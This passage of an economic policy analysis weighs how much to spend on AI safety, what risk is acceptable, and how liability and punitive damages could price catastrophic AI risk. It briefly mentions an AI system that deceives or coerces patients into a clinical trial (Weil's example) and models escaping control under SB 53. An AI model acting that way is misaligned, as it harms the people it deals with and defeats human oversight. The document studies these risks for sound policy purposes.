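Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk of extinction, and V is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. Jones sets η at 0.01 and δ at 1%. Dividing a life's value of $10 million by annual consumption of $56,000 gives a V of about 180. Multiplying the three gives 1.8%, which Jones offers as a lower bound.

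The full model adds a curve for how spending reduces the risk. In the baseline, the danger arrives after ten years, spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones then varies one input at a time.

| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP per year |
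|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove a fifth of the risk instead of half | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk instead of 50% | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million instead of $10 million | 8.3% |
| A life is worth $15 million | 20.2% |
| The danger arrives after 20 years instead of ten | 10.2% |
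| One future generation, as large as the present one, also counts | 29.5% |

The best budget is smaller both when spending does little to reduce the risk and when it is very effective, because in the second case a smaller sum achieves most of the possible reduction. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn inputs. The best share averaged 8.1%, but it was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was tiny or spending barely reduced it.

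The headline spending shares are inconsistent with the paper's other numbers. With Jones's inputs, removing all the removable risk would be worth about 60% of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 158% of one year's GDP and removes only two-thirds of that risk, so people would be better off spending nothing than spending that much. The March 2025 version of the paper seems to compare the value of a person's whole remaining life with the cost of one year's spending, although the spending continues for ten years.

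Counting all ten years has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. The 15.8% share would then be optimal for a risk of 10%, and the 8.3% share for a risk of 5%. At Jones's baseline risk of 1%, the optimal share would be zero, and spending would be worthwhile only if the risk exceeded about 2.4%. Similarly, the 1.8% lower bound makes sense as a one-time outlay, equivalent to 0.18% a year over a decade. For the United States, that is still about $50 billion a year, more than a hundred times Fox's estimate of global spending on alignment research.

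The case for a very large budget therefore depends on assuming a higher risk than Jones's baseline. The median answers from the 2023 survey of AI experts, 5% or 10% depending on the question, would justify spending a large share of GDP. The result also depends heavily on how much spending reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't say exactly what the right number is.

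### From a national budget to one firm's target

A share of GDP does not set a target for any particular firm, because Jones models the risk from AI development as a whole and includes no firms. A government could spend the money on public research or on defences against engineered viruses as well as on work inside AI companies. Dividing the total equally among developers would make little sense, because a firm that sells a customer-service chatbot adds far less danger than one that trains the most capable models. A firm's target depends on how much danger its own systems add and how much of that danger another million dollars of safety spending would remove.

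Jones calls the baseline calculation selfish because it gives no weight to future generations. But it still assumes that everyone pays together. One person acting alone would bear the full cost of a contribution and receive almost none of the benefit, much like the firm that would not develop a $30 million safety method for its rivals to copy. Jones notes that AI companies' choices impose huge costs on others, and asks whether governments should tax the chips used for AI and spend the revenue on safety research.

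Like the firm, a government that counts only its own residents undervalues safety, because extinction would also kill everyone else. A later extension of Jones's model adds concern for people abroad. Residents divide their income between consumption, AI safety and aid that saves lives in other countries. Their existing aid budgets indicate how much they value a stranger's life, and AI safety would protect about 8 billion strangers. On this basis, the best share of income to spend on AI safety rises from 1.8% to 4%.

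The extension starts from Jones's 1.8%, so it has the same problem with timing. Aid budgets are also an uncertain measure of concern for foreigners. Governments give aid for diplomatic reasons as well as to save lives, and the calculation uses programmes that survived recent cuts, which may be the most popular ones. The general point is more reliable. Even slight concern for foreigners can raise the target a great deal, because there are so many of them.

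### When waiting is worth it

People learn about a technology over time, so it may be best to wait before deciding whether to adopt it. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study an economy in which each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, the damage to the industries using it is proportional to its power, and some of them cannot switch back.

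In their numerical example, the probability that a disaster is coming starts at 20%, and a disaster that is coming takes 20 years on average to arrive. Each year without a disaster therefore lowers the probability that one is coming. By Bayes' rule, it falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3% after 40.

An industry should switch to the new technology once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss, so industries with the least to lose should switch first. The expected loss is the chance of a disaster now, times the chance that the industry could not switch back, times what it would then lose. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that half the industries could not switch back and that damage would be one to five times their output. Under these assumptions, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%.

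A technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, because it does more damage if it goes wrong and because a few years' delay sacrifices relatively little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. This holds only if the damage exceeds what the technology produces. If the damage is smaller, faster improvement justifies faster adoption.

Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn about a technology's harms at the same speed whether or not anyone uses it. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows how much this assumption matters. His model has two periods. If a system is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of potential users who have it.

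Suppose an AI system brings $10 million of benefits a year but has a 35% chance of being harmful, in which case it also does $30 million of damage a year. (These figures are invented, and the calculation ignores discounting.) Releasing it loses an expected $500,000 a year, so society should never release it if there is no prospect of learning more about whether it is harmful.

If a release is reversible, society should give the system to everyone at once. It expects to lose $0.5 million in the first year, but it learns whether the system is harmful and can withdraw it if so. The system has a 65% chance of being harmless, so the second year is worth $6.5 million in expectation, for a total expected gain of $6 million. If society cannot withdraw the system, it also faces a 35% chance of losing another $20 million in the second year, and the total becomes an expected loss of $1 million. Releasing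 the system to half the users would then have an expected gain of $1 million, because it reveals some of the harm while limiting how much of it society cannot undo.

Suppose a laboratory could detect half of all harmful systems within a year, before anyone used them. Waiting for its results would gain $3 million. This is more than a partial release would gain if the system could not be withdrawn, but not more than a full release would gain if it could.

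In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans himself recommends running more small-scale experiments instead of pausing AI development. This suits the harms he mostly has in mind, such as misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, because people can notice and partly repair them. It would not suit a danger whose first visible sign was a catastrophe, because developers would have to learn what they could about it before release. But Gans points out that laboratory tests can miss harms that arise from how people respond to a system in wide use.

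### Objections to the method

The probabilities are guesses, but the target amount of safety effort doesn't depend heavily on the starting risk. Doubling or halving that risk in the running example moves the target by only $14 million. Analysts can also work backwards to find how high the risk would have to be for a measure to be worth its cost, as with the 2.4% threshold above. People who disagree about the exact risk may still agree on whether it exceeds the threshold. But calculating the threshold requires a guess about how much the spending would reduce the risk, which surveys of AI researchers can't provide.

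A more technical objection is that extreme outcomes can dominate the sum. Suppose the harm in the running example varies, and each tenfold increase in harm makes an accident only five times rarer. Accidents that do $1 billion of harm then account for 80% of cases and contribute $0.8 billion to the average. Those that do $10 billion contribute $1.6 billion, those that do $100 billion contribute $3.2 billion, and the contribution keeps doubling with each tenfold increase in harm. The average therefore depends on the maximum harm the analyst assumes, and nobody has data that could settle which maximum is right. With a maximum of $100 trillion, the average harm is about $50 billion, the target is $111 million, and the release is worthwhile. Raising the maximum tenfold raises the target to $125 million, and the release is no longer worthwhile.

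In 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman proved a stronger version of this for climate change and called it the dismal theorem. People have limited data on catastrophes, so they cannot rule out extreme losses, and the probability they should assign to such losses shrinks only slowly as the losses grow. If the value of an extra dollar also grows without limit as people approach having nothing, then the expected value of carrying one more dollar into the future is infinite, and cost-benefit analysis would recommend sacrificing almost everything today.

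Critics, including William Nordhaus, replied that the theorem needs both assumptions and that neither always holds. Jones's models avoid an infinite expected loss by limiting what a person can lose to the value of the rest of that person's life. Weitzman had considered a similar limit, but he pointed out that the answer then depends heavily on the limit chosen. AI might also prevent some catastrophes, such as pandemics, so a fair calculation needs to include extreme benefits as well as extreme losses.

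Whether future people count can matter more than any of the measurements. If trillions of possible descendants count as much as people alive today, almost any sacrifice would be justified to make extinction slightly less likely. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that democratic governments cannot use reasoning that would require so much sacrifice from the present generation, and don't need to, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. On Jones's curve, with all ten years of cost counted, ordinary analysis supports spending much more if the risk is 5% but not if it is 1%. Giving weight to a single future generation would lower the threshold risk from 2.4% to 0.8%.

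Jones points out that the models treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person faces the same risk either way. Many people think extinction is much worse, which would call for a higher target.

Finally, the total net benefit doesn't show who bears the risk. At the target level in the running example, the release is worth $42 million overall. Users gain $50 million and the firm about $10 million, while outsiders lose $18 million in expectation and receive nothing. The surplus is large enough to compensate outsiders, but cost-benefit analysis doesn't require anyone to pay them, and those who die can't be compensated.

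One reply is to give more weight to harm that falls on people who are poor or who gain nothing from the product. If each dollar of harm to outsiders counted three times, the target would rise from $78 million to $99 million and the acceptable risk would fall from 0.2% to 0.07%. Economists have no neutral way to choose that weight, so the choice is a political judgement. Another option is to limit the risk a firm may impose on any one person, whatever the total benefit.

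## Setting the target by public and political judgement

Someone has to choose the limit on the risk that a firm may impose on any one person, because a cost-benefit calculation does not produce one. *Acceptable risk* is the most risk that a society will let an activity create, whereas optimal risk is what remains at the cost-benefit target. Acceptable risk can be lower or higher than optimal risk. A society may refuse a risk that passes the cost-benefit test if the risk falls on people who never agreed to it. It may also accept a risk that fails the test, as most countries arguably do by letting people smoke.

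*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports a survey of 933 Australians, half of whom would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. The result shows how widely public judgement can differ from a calculation of expected years of life. For someone with 40 years left to live, accepting the bargain would raise expected remaining life to 59.4 years (99% of 60), even if the catastrophe would kill them at once. Those who refused may have doubted that the benefits would arrive, or thought that nobody has the right to gamble with everyone's life.

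### Ways of finding a limit

One approach is to look at the risks people already accept, as Chauncey Starr did in a 1969 article in *Science*. Starr was an engineer who developed some of the first methods of risk analysis for nuclear technology, according to *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). He estimated deaths per hour of exposure for activities such as driving, flying and hunting, and compared them with the benefits. For similar benefits, people seemed to accept about a thousand times more risk from activities they chose than from those imposed on them. The risk they accepted also rose with roughly the third power of the benefit, so twice the benefit went with about eight times the risk.

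If Starr was right, a limit for AI should depend on whether the people in danger chose the risk. Someone who lets an AI agent manage their savings has chosen that risk, unlike someone who dies of a virus that a stranger designed with an AI's help. But his method needs a record of past deaths, and there is none for AI catastrophes. It also treats any risk people put up with as acceptable, even though they may not know about it or may have no way to avoid it.

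In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff and four co-authors asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, and their spouses to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The respondents also judged how much safer each one should be, or how much riskier it could be and still be acceptable. They thought the existing risk of most of the activities and technologies was too high, which undermines Starr's assumption that people are content with the risks they live with. They set stricter limits for dangers that were new, involuntary or dreaded, and a catastrophe caused by AI would be all three. But the sample was small and far from typical, and people can ask for more safety in a questionnaire without giving anything up for it.

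A legitimate political process can also set the limit. Elected representatives, or a regulator answerable to them, publish a proposal with reasons, hear the people it would affect, and decide. They can use evidence about behaviour and opinion without being bound by either. Unlike a survey, this process makes somebody responsible for the result. However, well-organised groups may dominate it.

### Limits for reactors and aircraft

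Regulators of nuclear power and aviation have set numerical limits on risk in several ways. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission spent several years on public meetings, drafts and a trial period before it adopted safety goals in 1986. Under these goals, a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' existing risk of accidental death, and no more than 0.1% to their existing risk of dying from cancer. Americans then had about a 1-in-2,000 chance a year of dying in an accident, so the first limit came to about 1 in 2 million a year. The Commission uses the goals mainly to judge its own rules, not to decide whether a particular plant may run.

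Britain's "tolerability of risk" bands followed a long public inquiry into a proposed reactor, Sizewell B. Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive, the safety regulator, publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable. The Executive did so in 1988 and revised the document in 1992. It set the limit for workers at 1 death per 1,000 workers a year, close to the risk in the most dangerous ordinary jobs, and the general limit for the public at 1 in 10,000. It considered risks below 1 in a million broadly acceptable.

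When the risk to the public falls between those two figures, an operator must keep reducing it until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This combines a fixed limit with a cost-benefit test that deliberately favours safety. If "grossly disproportionate" meant three to one, the firm in the running example would have to spend about $100 million, which is similar to counting harm to outsiders three times.

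The Executive later added a guideline for accidents that kill many people at once. It set the limit for a single industrial site at a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 50 or more people, and it regards any higher chance as intolerable. It took the figure from the level of risk that society had been prepared to tolerate around the refineries and gas stores on Canvey Island, near London.

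Regulators derived the aviation limit by dividing an overall accident rate among possible failures. They began with the historical rate of serious accidents, about one per million flight hours, of which about a tenth came from failures of the aircraft's systems. New designs should do no worse, so all such failures together could cause at most one accident in 10 million hours. The regulators then assumed, by their own account arbitrarily, that an airliner has about 100 possible failures that could destroy it. They divided the limit equally among these, which allowed each failure a rate of 1 in a billion per flight hour.

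The limits on individual risk would be very strict if applied to AI. A 1% annual risk of human extinction exposes every person to a 1% annual risk of death, which is 100 times the British limit for the public and about 20,000 times the American goal for prompt deaths near a reactor. In one version of Jones's cost-benefit model, by contrast, society should accept a 1% annual risk of extinction for 40 years.

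### How safe people want AI to be

Few pollsters ask the public to put a number on acceptable AI risk, though Noetel's survey comes closest. It found that 94% of Australians wanted AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the risk of death is about 1 in 30 million per flight. To cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay. Respondents could support a delay because they prefer 0.5% to 5%, without finding 0.5% acceptable. Noetel calculates from expert forecasts that the risk from AI is at least 4,000 times the aviation standard. However, the forecasts cover a catastrophe at any time before 2100, while the aviation figure is per flight. The respondents also endorsed a familiar comparison and did not choose a rate of deaths.

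American pollsters mostly ask about the speed or priorities of AI development. In a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, 73% said developing AI safely and responsibly was more important than the US staying ahead, and 23% said the opposite, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a similar split among 1,001 registered voters in December 2025. Eight in ten chose a careful approach, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. An AP-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) found that 64% thought development was "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow".

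Questions that make people choose between slowing AI down and developing it faster than China hide that many want both. A survey of 2,051 adults for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans would rather slow AI down than stop it, and that most also think the US must develop it faster than China.

The policies people choose in surveys depend heavily on the options offered. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* covers a January 2025 survey of 1,228 people by the AI Policy Institute. When the options included mandatory safety measures with government approval before release, 73% chose them and 7% chose no regulation. When the only options were a ban on more powerful systems or no regulation, 48% chose the ban and 18% chose no regulation. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), based on 1,007 likely voters,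 again found that a majority preferred safe deployment to either extreme.

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) found that most of the 2,000 adults surveyed opposed developing human-level AI until it can be "proven safe and controllable". The institute campaigns for stricter rules, and the poll's wording sets a standard that no reactor or aircraft meets. Together, the polls are good evidence that people want more caution than they think they are getting, but they do not show whether the limit on risk should be 1%, 0.1% or one in a million.

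The polls also measure opinions that few people vote on. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI among their top two issues.

### The limits now in use for AI

California and New York have both written into law how much harm counts as catastrophic. *California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's most capable models will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and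 Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) uses the same definition. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026).

Neither law limits how probable such a catastrophe may be. Large developers must publish and follow a framework with thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but they choose the thresholds themselves. The firm in the running example could release its system with a 2% chance of doing $10 billion of harm and comply with both laws, as long as its published framework allowed that.

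Developers can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must decide in advance what would make each systemic risk acceptable, justify their criteria and allow a safety margin. If the risk is not acceptable, they must not go ahead with the model. But the code sets no maximum probability for these risks. Developers must define tiers of risk by what a model can do, and may add estimates of risk.

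Companies' own limits work in much the same way. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with the nuclear and aviation figures. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, such as whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and reaching one triggers extra safeguards. A capability threshold has the advantage of being testable, but it is only a stand-in for risk, because the same model is more dangerous if thieves can steal it or if more people want to misuse it.

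| Limit | Harm | Highest probability allowed | Who chooses the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation guidance | Loss of an aircraft through one type of failure | 1 in a billion per flight hour | Regulator |
| British limit for the public | Death of any one person | 1 in 10,000 a year | Regulator, after a public inquiry |
| British guideline for major accidents | 50 or more deaths at one site | 1 in 5,000 a year | Regulator |
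| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage | None stated | Legislature defines the harm, developer the thresholds |
| EU code of practice | Systemic risks, such as loss of control | None stated | Developer |
| Company frameworks | Usually a dangerous capability | Usually none stated | Developer |

Many companies also judge a model by its *marginal risk*, the risk it adds to a baseline such as a rival's model or their own previous one. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can then rise unnoticed. If each release is allowed to be up to 10% riskier than the one before, eight releases can more than double the risk even though each stays within the limit.

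### From a national ceiling to one firm's duty

Suppose a legislature allowed at most a 1% chance a year of a serious AI accident anywhere in the country. A firm cannot comply with this national limit until someone decides what share of that risk it may create. If five firms each release four models a year and share the limit equally, each of the 20 models gets 1% ÷ 20, or 0.05%. This calculation assumes the risks are independent and adds them up, which is a close approximation to the exact figure of 0.0502%.

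In the running example, 20 models at the private risk level of 2% a year each would have a one-in-three chance of causing at least one accident a year. If every firm met the cost-benefit target of 0.2%, the chance would still be about 4%. A ceiling of 0.05% would require $106 million of safety effort per model and reduce the expected social surplus from each release by $13 million, from $42 million to $29 million. The firm would also make a loss of about $16 million, so a profit-seeking firm would drop the product.

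Correlated accidents can mislead a regulator. Accidents may share a cause, such as a training method that every firm uses. In the extreme case, either all 20 models fail in a given year or none does. If each model has a 0.05% risk, the chance of any accident is only 0.05%, well under the ceiling. But the expected number of accidents is the same, because the country gets 20 at once every 2,000 years on average instead of one a century. The total harm is greater if hospitals and emergency services cannot cope with 20 simultaneous accidents. A regulator who looked only at the chance of any accident might even raise each model's permitted risk to 1%, and so allow 20 times as much expected harm.

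Adding up the individual risks is therefore the cautious rule, since the chance of at least one accident can never exceed the sum. But the sum is only as accurate as the estimates in it, which can all be wrong for the same reason. For example, every firm might rely on a test that has a one-in-ten chance of missing a danger that puts each model's true risk at 1%. There would then be a one-in-ten chance that the country is running an 18% risk of an accident every year, and comparing the firms with one another would not reveal it.

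The division also depends on what the regulator counts. If models stay in use for two years and remain equally dangerous throughout, 40 are in use at any time and each model's yearly allowance halves to 0.025%. If a sixth firm enters the market and releases four models, everyone's share falls by a sixth. A limit per model rewards a firm for putting more into each release, which a yearly limit per firm would avoid.

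Dividing a risk allowance equally between firms costs more than necessary, though the excess can be small. Suppose halving the risk costs one firm $14 million and another $28 million, and the two share an allowance of 0.1%. Equal shares require $318 million of safety effort in total. The cheapest division gives the second firm twice the share of the first and saves only $3 million. Giving a full share to a simple chatbot that hardly needs one would waste more.

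### What moves the political target

Public tolerance of risk changes with events. If visible failures make people more cautious, as assumed in the case against funding ordinary safety work, incidents and safety effort form a feedback loop. More dangerous AI causes more incidents, people respond with more safety effort, incidents become rarer, and the pressure for more effort eases. The risk-awareness equilibrium is the level of safety effort at which these effects balance.

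A toy version with invented units shows how it behaves. Suppose the number of visible incidents a year equals the danger of AI divided by safety effort, and public pressure keeps safety effort equal to the number of incidents. If the danger is 100, both settle at 10. If the danger quadruples, both settle at 20, so incidents double even though society responds. Now suppose the danger is 100 again, and outsiders do safety work that would halve the number of incidents if nothing else changed. The firms reduce their own safety effort in response, and incidents fall by only 29%. Outside work therefore loses part of its effect, and how much it loses depends on how strongly pressure reacts to incidents, which nobody has measured.

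The loop would give almost no protection against a danger that produced no small incidents first. The new state laws may also inform officials better than they inform voters. Developers must report critical safety incidents, but the reports are exempt from public-records requests. The public will instead get anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York.

There is some evidence that the loop exists. The nuclear safety goals followed Three Mile Island, and several AI companies paused training after the incidents of 2026. Public opinion has moved less than one might expect. The share of Americans who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, which is within the sampling error of two such polls. Congress had not passed a federal limit by then either. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say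 AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that President Trump instead met technology executives, who he said had signed a "constitution" to police themselves.

Lobbying can lower the safety target, especially while few voters treat AI as a priority. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the RAISE bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of any model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage. The amended law replaced the ban with duties to publish and report. In a statement in EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, Alex Bores, one of the bill's sponsors, spoke of "last-ditch attempts from AI oligarchs" to kill it. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* reports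 that California's governor vetoed an earlier safety bill, SB 1047, after major lobbying campaigns by the technology industry.

The sequence is consistent with lobbying having weakened the law, but doesn't prove that it did. New York's governor also wanted a common standard with California. One threshold even became stricter, falling from more than 100 people in an early version of SB 53 to more than 50 in a later one, according to California State Assembly analyses. However, lowering that threshold adds little burden for firms when the law sets no maximum probability.

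International rivalry affects the safety target because delay could let a rival get ahead. The Los Angeles Times reports that Trump opposes slowing down because he fears China would gain an advantage. A rival's recklessness does not by itself make domestic safety less valuable. If a foreign country creates a 3% risk of a worldwide catastrophe, cutting the domestic risk from 3% to 1% still removes about two percentage points. Rivalry justifies a looser limit only if strict rules would give the lead to someone more dangerous, or if losing the lead would itself be a disaster.

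Foreigners, children and future generations are among the people at risk, but they do not vote in California or answer American polls. The legal definitions also exclude some victims. A million separate frauds costing $1,001 each would cause more than $1 billion in losses, but no single incident would exceed that amount. Caution also has victims who are hard to count, such as people who would die during a ten-year delay from diseases that AI might have helped to cure.

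### Whether firms should set their own limits

A firm that chooses its own limit has a conflict of interest. In the running example, it would sincerely report that 2% is the right level of risk, because it counts only its own tenth of the harm. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* argues that the lack of a socially accepted limit has let AI developers substitute thresholds that nobody can verify, described in the language of safety engineering. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no public consultation or advice from regulators about acceptable risk in one developer's framework, and scored it zero on that criterion. SB 53 and the RAISE Act may make this worse, since they penalise a developer for breaking its own framework, which gives it a reason to promise less.

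Firms know more than legislators about what their models can do, and a numerical target fixed by law could go out of date within months. Several firms published safety frameworks before any law required them to, and SB 53 builds on that practice. A public process can also choose a bad target. Critics of nuclear regulation argue that very strict limits on reactors kept open coal plants that killed far more people than the reactors would have.

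These points support giving firms a large part in the technical work but not in deciding how much danger the public must accept. In aviation, the regulator sets a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and the manufacturer works out which parts could fail and shows that the design meets the limit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) discusses a similar arrangement for AI, in which a limit on risk can influence release decisions indirectly, through the capability thresholds that engineers test.

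Nobody can yet show that an AI model's risk is 0.05% and not 0.5%, whereas an aircraft maker can estimate failure rates from tests and decades of flights. A public limit would still be useful because it would require the firm to explain why a given capability threshold keeps the risk below the limit, and let outsiders dispute the explanation. At present a firm can meet its own threshold without saying what probability of disaster it considers acceptable.

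## Liability and insurance

A limit on risk has little effect unless a firm loses money by exceeding it. Liability law can make a firm lose money for causing harm without anyone choosing a limit first. If the firm in the running example had to compensate everyone its system harmed, its exposure would rise to the full $10 billion and its safety effort would rise to the $78 million target.

### Strict liability and negligence

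Under *strict liability*, a firm pays for the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Under *negligence*, it pays only if it took less care than the law required. To compare the two, suppose from here on that damages are the firm's only loss from an accident.

Under strict liability, a court needs to know how much harm occurred and whether the firm's system caused it. The firm works out which precautions are worth their cost. Under negligence, the court also has to decide how much care was due, so it needs to know what each precaution costs and how much risk that precaution removes. If the court sets the standard of care at $78 million, the firm complies, because falling short would cost the firm at least $98 million in precautions and expected damages.

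A court can do harm more easily by setting the standard too low than by setting it too high. If it requires only $50 million in safety spending, the firm spends exactly that and leaves a risk of 0.82%. If it requires $100 million, the firm ignores the standard, spends $78 million and accepts liability for damages.

In negligence cases, courts find it easier to fault a firm for skipping a known precaution than for failing to invent a new one. Strict liability gives firms a reason to invent new ones, which matters in a field with few established precautions. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, favours strict liability for AI. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* suggests that state legislatures could tell courts to apply it to specified kinds of AI harm.

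The objection that full liability may deter useful products applies mainly to strict liability. Under negligence, a careful firm does not pay for the remaining risk, so it spends $78 million, earns $90 million and releases its product. But negligence would also let it release a product that costs society more than it is worth. If the product were worth only the $90 million that users paid, the firm would still sell it, even though it would cost society $98 million once the remaining risk is included.

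Neither rule works well if victims cannot prove what caused their injuries. After an attack with an engineered virus, for example, investigators might never learn whether the attacker relied on a chatbot or a textbook. If victims could prove causation in only half of cases, the firm's exposure under strict liability would fall to $5 billion. It would then spend $64 million on safety and leave a risk of 0.4%. Courts could in principle double the damages in successful cases to make up for the unsuccessful ones, but they would have to know what share of victims cannot prove causation.

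### When damages exceed the firm's assets

Now suppose the firm has only $4 billion. It cannot lose more than that, so under strict liability it spends about $60 million on safety and leaves a 0.5% risk of an accident. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out that once an accident is bad enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to care how much worse the harm gets.

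Negligence copes better with this problem, up to a point, because a firm that meets the standard escapes damages altogether.

| Firm's assets | Effort and remaining risk under strict liability | Effort and remaining risk under negligence ($78 million standard) |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $78 million, 0.2% | $78 million, 0.2% |
| $4 billion | $60 million, 0.5% | $78 million, 0.2% |
| $3 billion | $54 million, 0.67% | $54 million, 0.67% |
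| $1 billion | $32 million, 2% | $32 million, 2% |

With $4 billion, the firm would face a total cost of about $80 million if it fell short, so it prefers to comply at a cost of $78 million. The difference is so small that a one-in-ten chance that victims fail to prove the lapse would make the firm cut its safety spending to $58 million.

Limited assets also act as a hidden subsidy for releasing the product. Under strict liability, the $4 billion firm expects to pay $80 million in total, so it releases the system, and society gains $30 million. Society would gain $42 million at the target, but nothing if the firm faced full liability and dropped the product. At least for products like this one, a remedy that restores the missing $6 billion therefore also needs to pay the firm something for the benefits it doesn't capture.

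Whether an AI firm is judgment-proof depends on the size of the accident. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* puts the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company at roughly $20 billion. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have net assets in the hundreds of billions and could pay that themselves. Smaller developers might not be able to, since much of their value lies in software and staff, which creditors cannot easily sell. The analysis dates from 2025 and counts Anthropic among the smaller companies, which is doubtful after its share sale in 2026. But *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of Covid-19 to the United States, the second of which is more than any AI company could pay.

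### Punitive damages in smaller cases

One objection to liability is that damages come too late for irreversible harm. For example, nobody could sue if an AI system killed everyone. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which compensation would not be feasible. He proposes charging for that risk in advance, through punitive damages (a payment on top of compensation) in smaller cases linked to the same risk.

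In his example, an AI system runs a clinical trial and deceives or coerces patients into taking part. Some fall ill and sue. This behavior shows that the developer released a system that does not reliably do what its makers intended, and a more capable system with the same fault might have caused a catastrophe. If training and releasing the system created a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, the developer would owe a millionth of the damages assigned to human extinction, divided among all the cases linked to that risk.

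Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives the award to one plaintiff as

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

N is the expected harm for which no court could make the firm pay. CP is the plaintiff's compensation, and CT is the total compensable harm expected from the firm's conduct. EP is an elasticity, the percentage by which the uninsurable risk falls when precautions cut the plaintiff's kind of injury by 1%. EA is the average of this elasticity across all compensable injuries.

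In the running example, suppose that ten smaller accidents of equal size occur for each catastrophe on average, and that the same safety effort prevents both. The $4 billion firm leaves $6 billion of each catastrophe unpaid. If p is the probability of a catastrophe, N is $6 billion × p, and the expected number of smaller accidents is 10p. Each small case therefore carries a tenth of $6 billion, or $600 million, whatever p is. The firm's expected bill is p × ($4 billion + 10 × $600 million), exactly as if it could pay the whole $10 billion, and it spends $78 million on safety. (This leaves out compensation for the smaller accidents themselves, which would add to both the target and the firm's exposure.)

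The elasticities concentrate punitive damages on the kinds of accidents whose prevention would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. Suppose five of the ten accidents involve deception, and halving that kind of accident also halves the risk of catastrophe. The other five are ordinary software errors unrelated to that risk. Each deception case then results in $1.2 billion in punitive damages, and the software errors result in none.

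Without that weighting, a firm could save money by suppressing the small accidents that warn the public, without reducing the catastrophic risk. Weil concedes this danger in a comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. The formula offers some further protection. If the firm suppresses eight of the ten accidents but leaves the catastrophic risk unchanged, the remaining two lead to awards of $3 billion each, and its expected bill stays the same. But if only one accident is left, the $6 billion award exceeds the firm's assets, and if none are left, the firm pays nothing. For the same reason, Weil acknowledges in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI that liability does not work well for catastrophes that are unlikely to be preceded by any warning.

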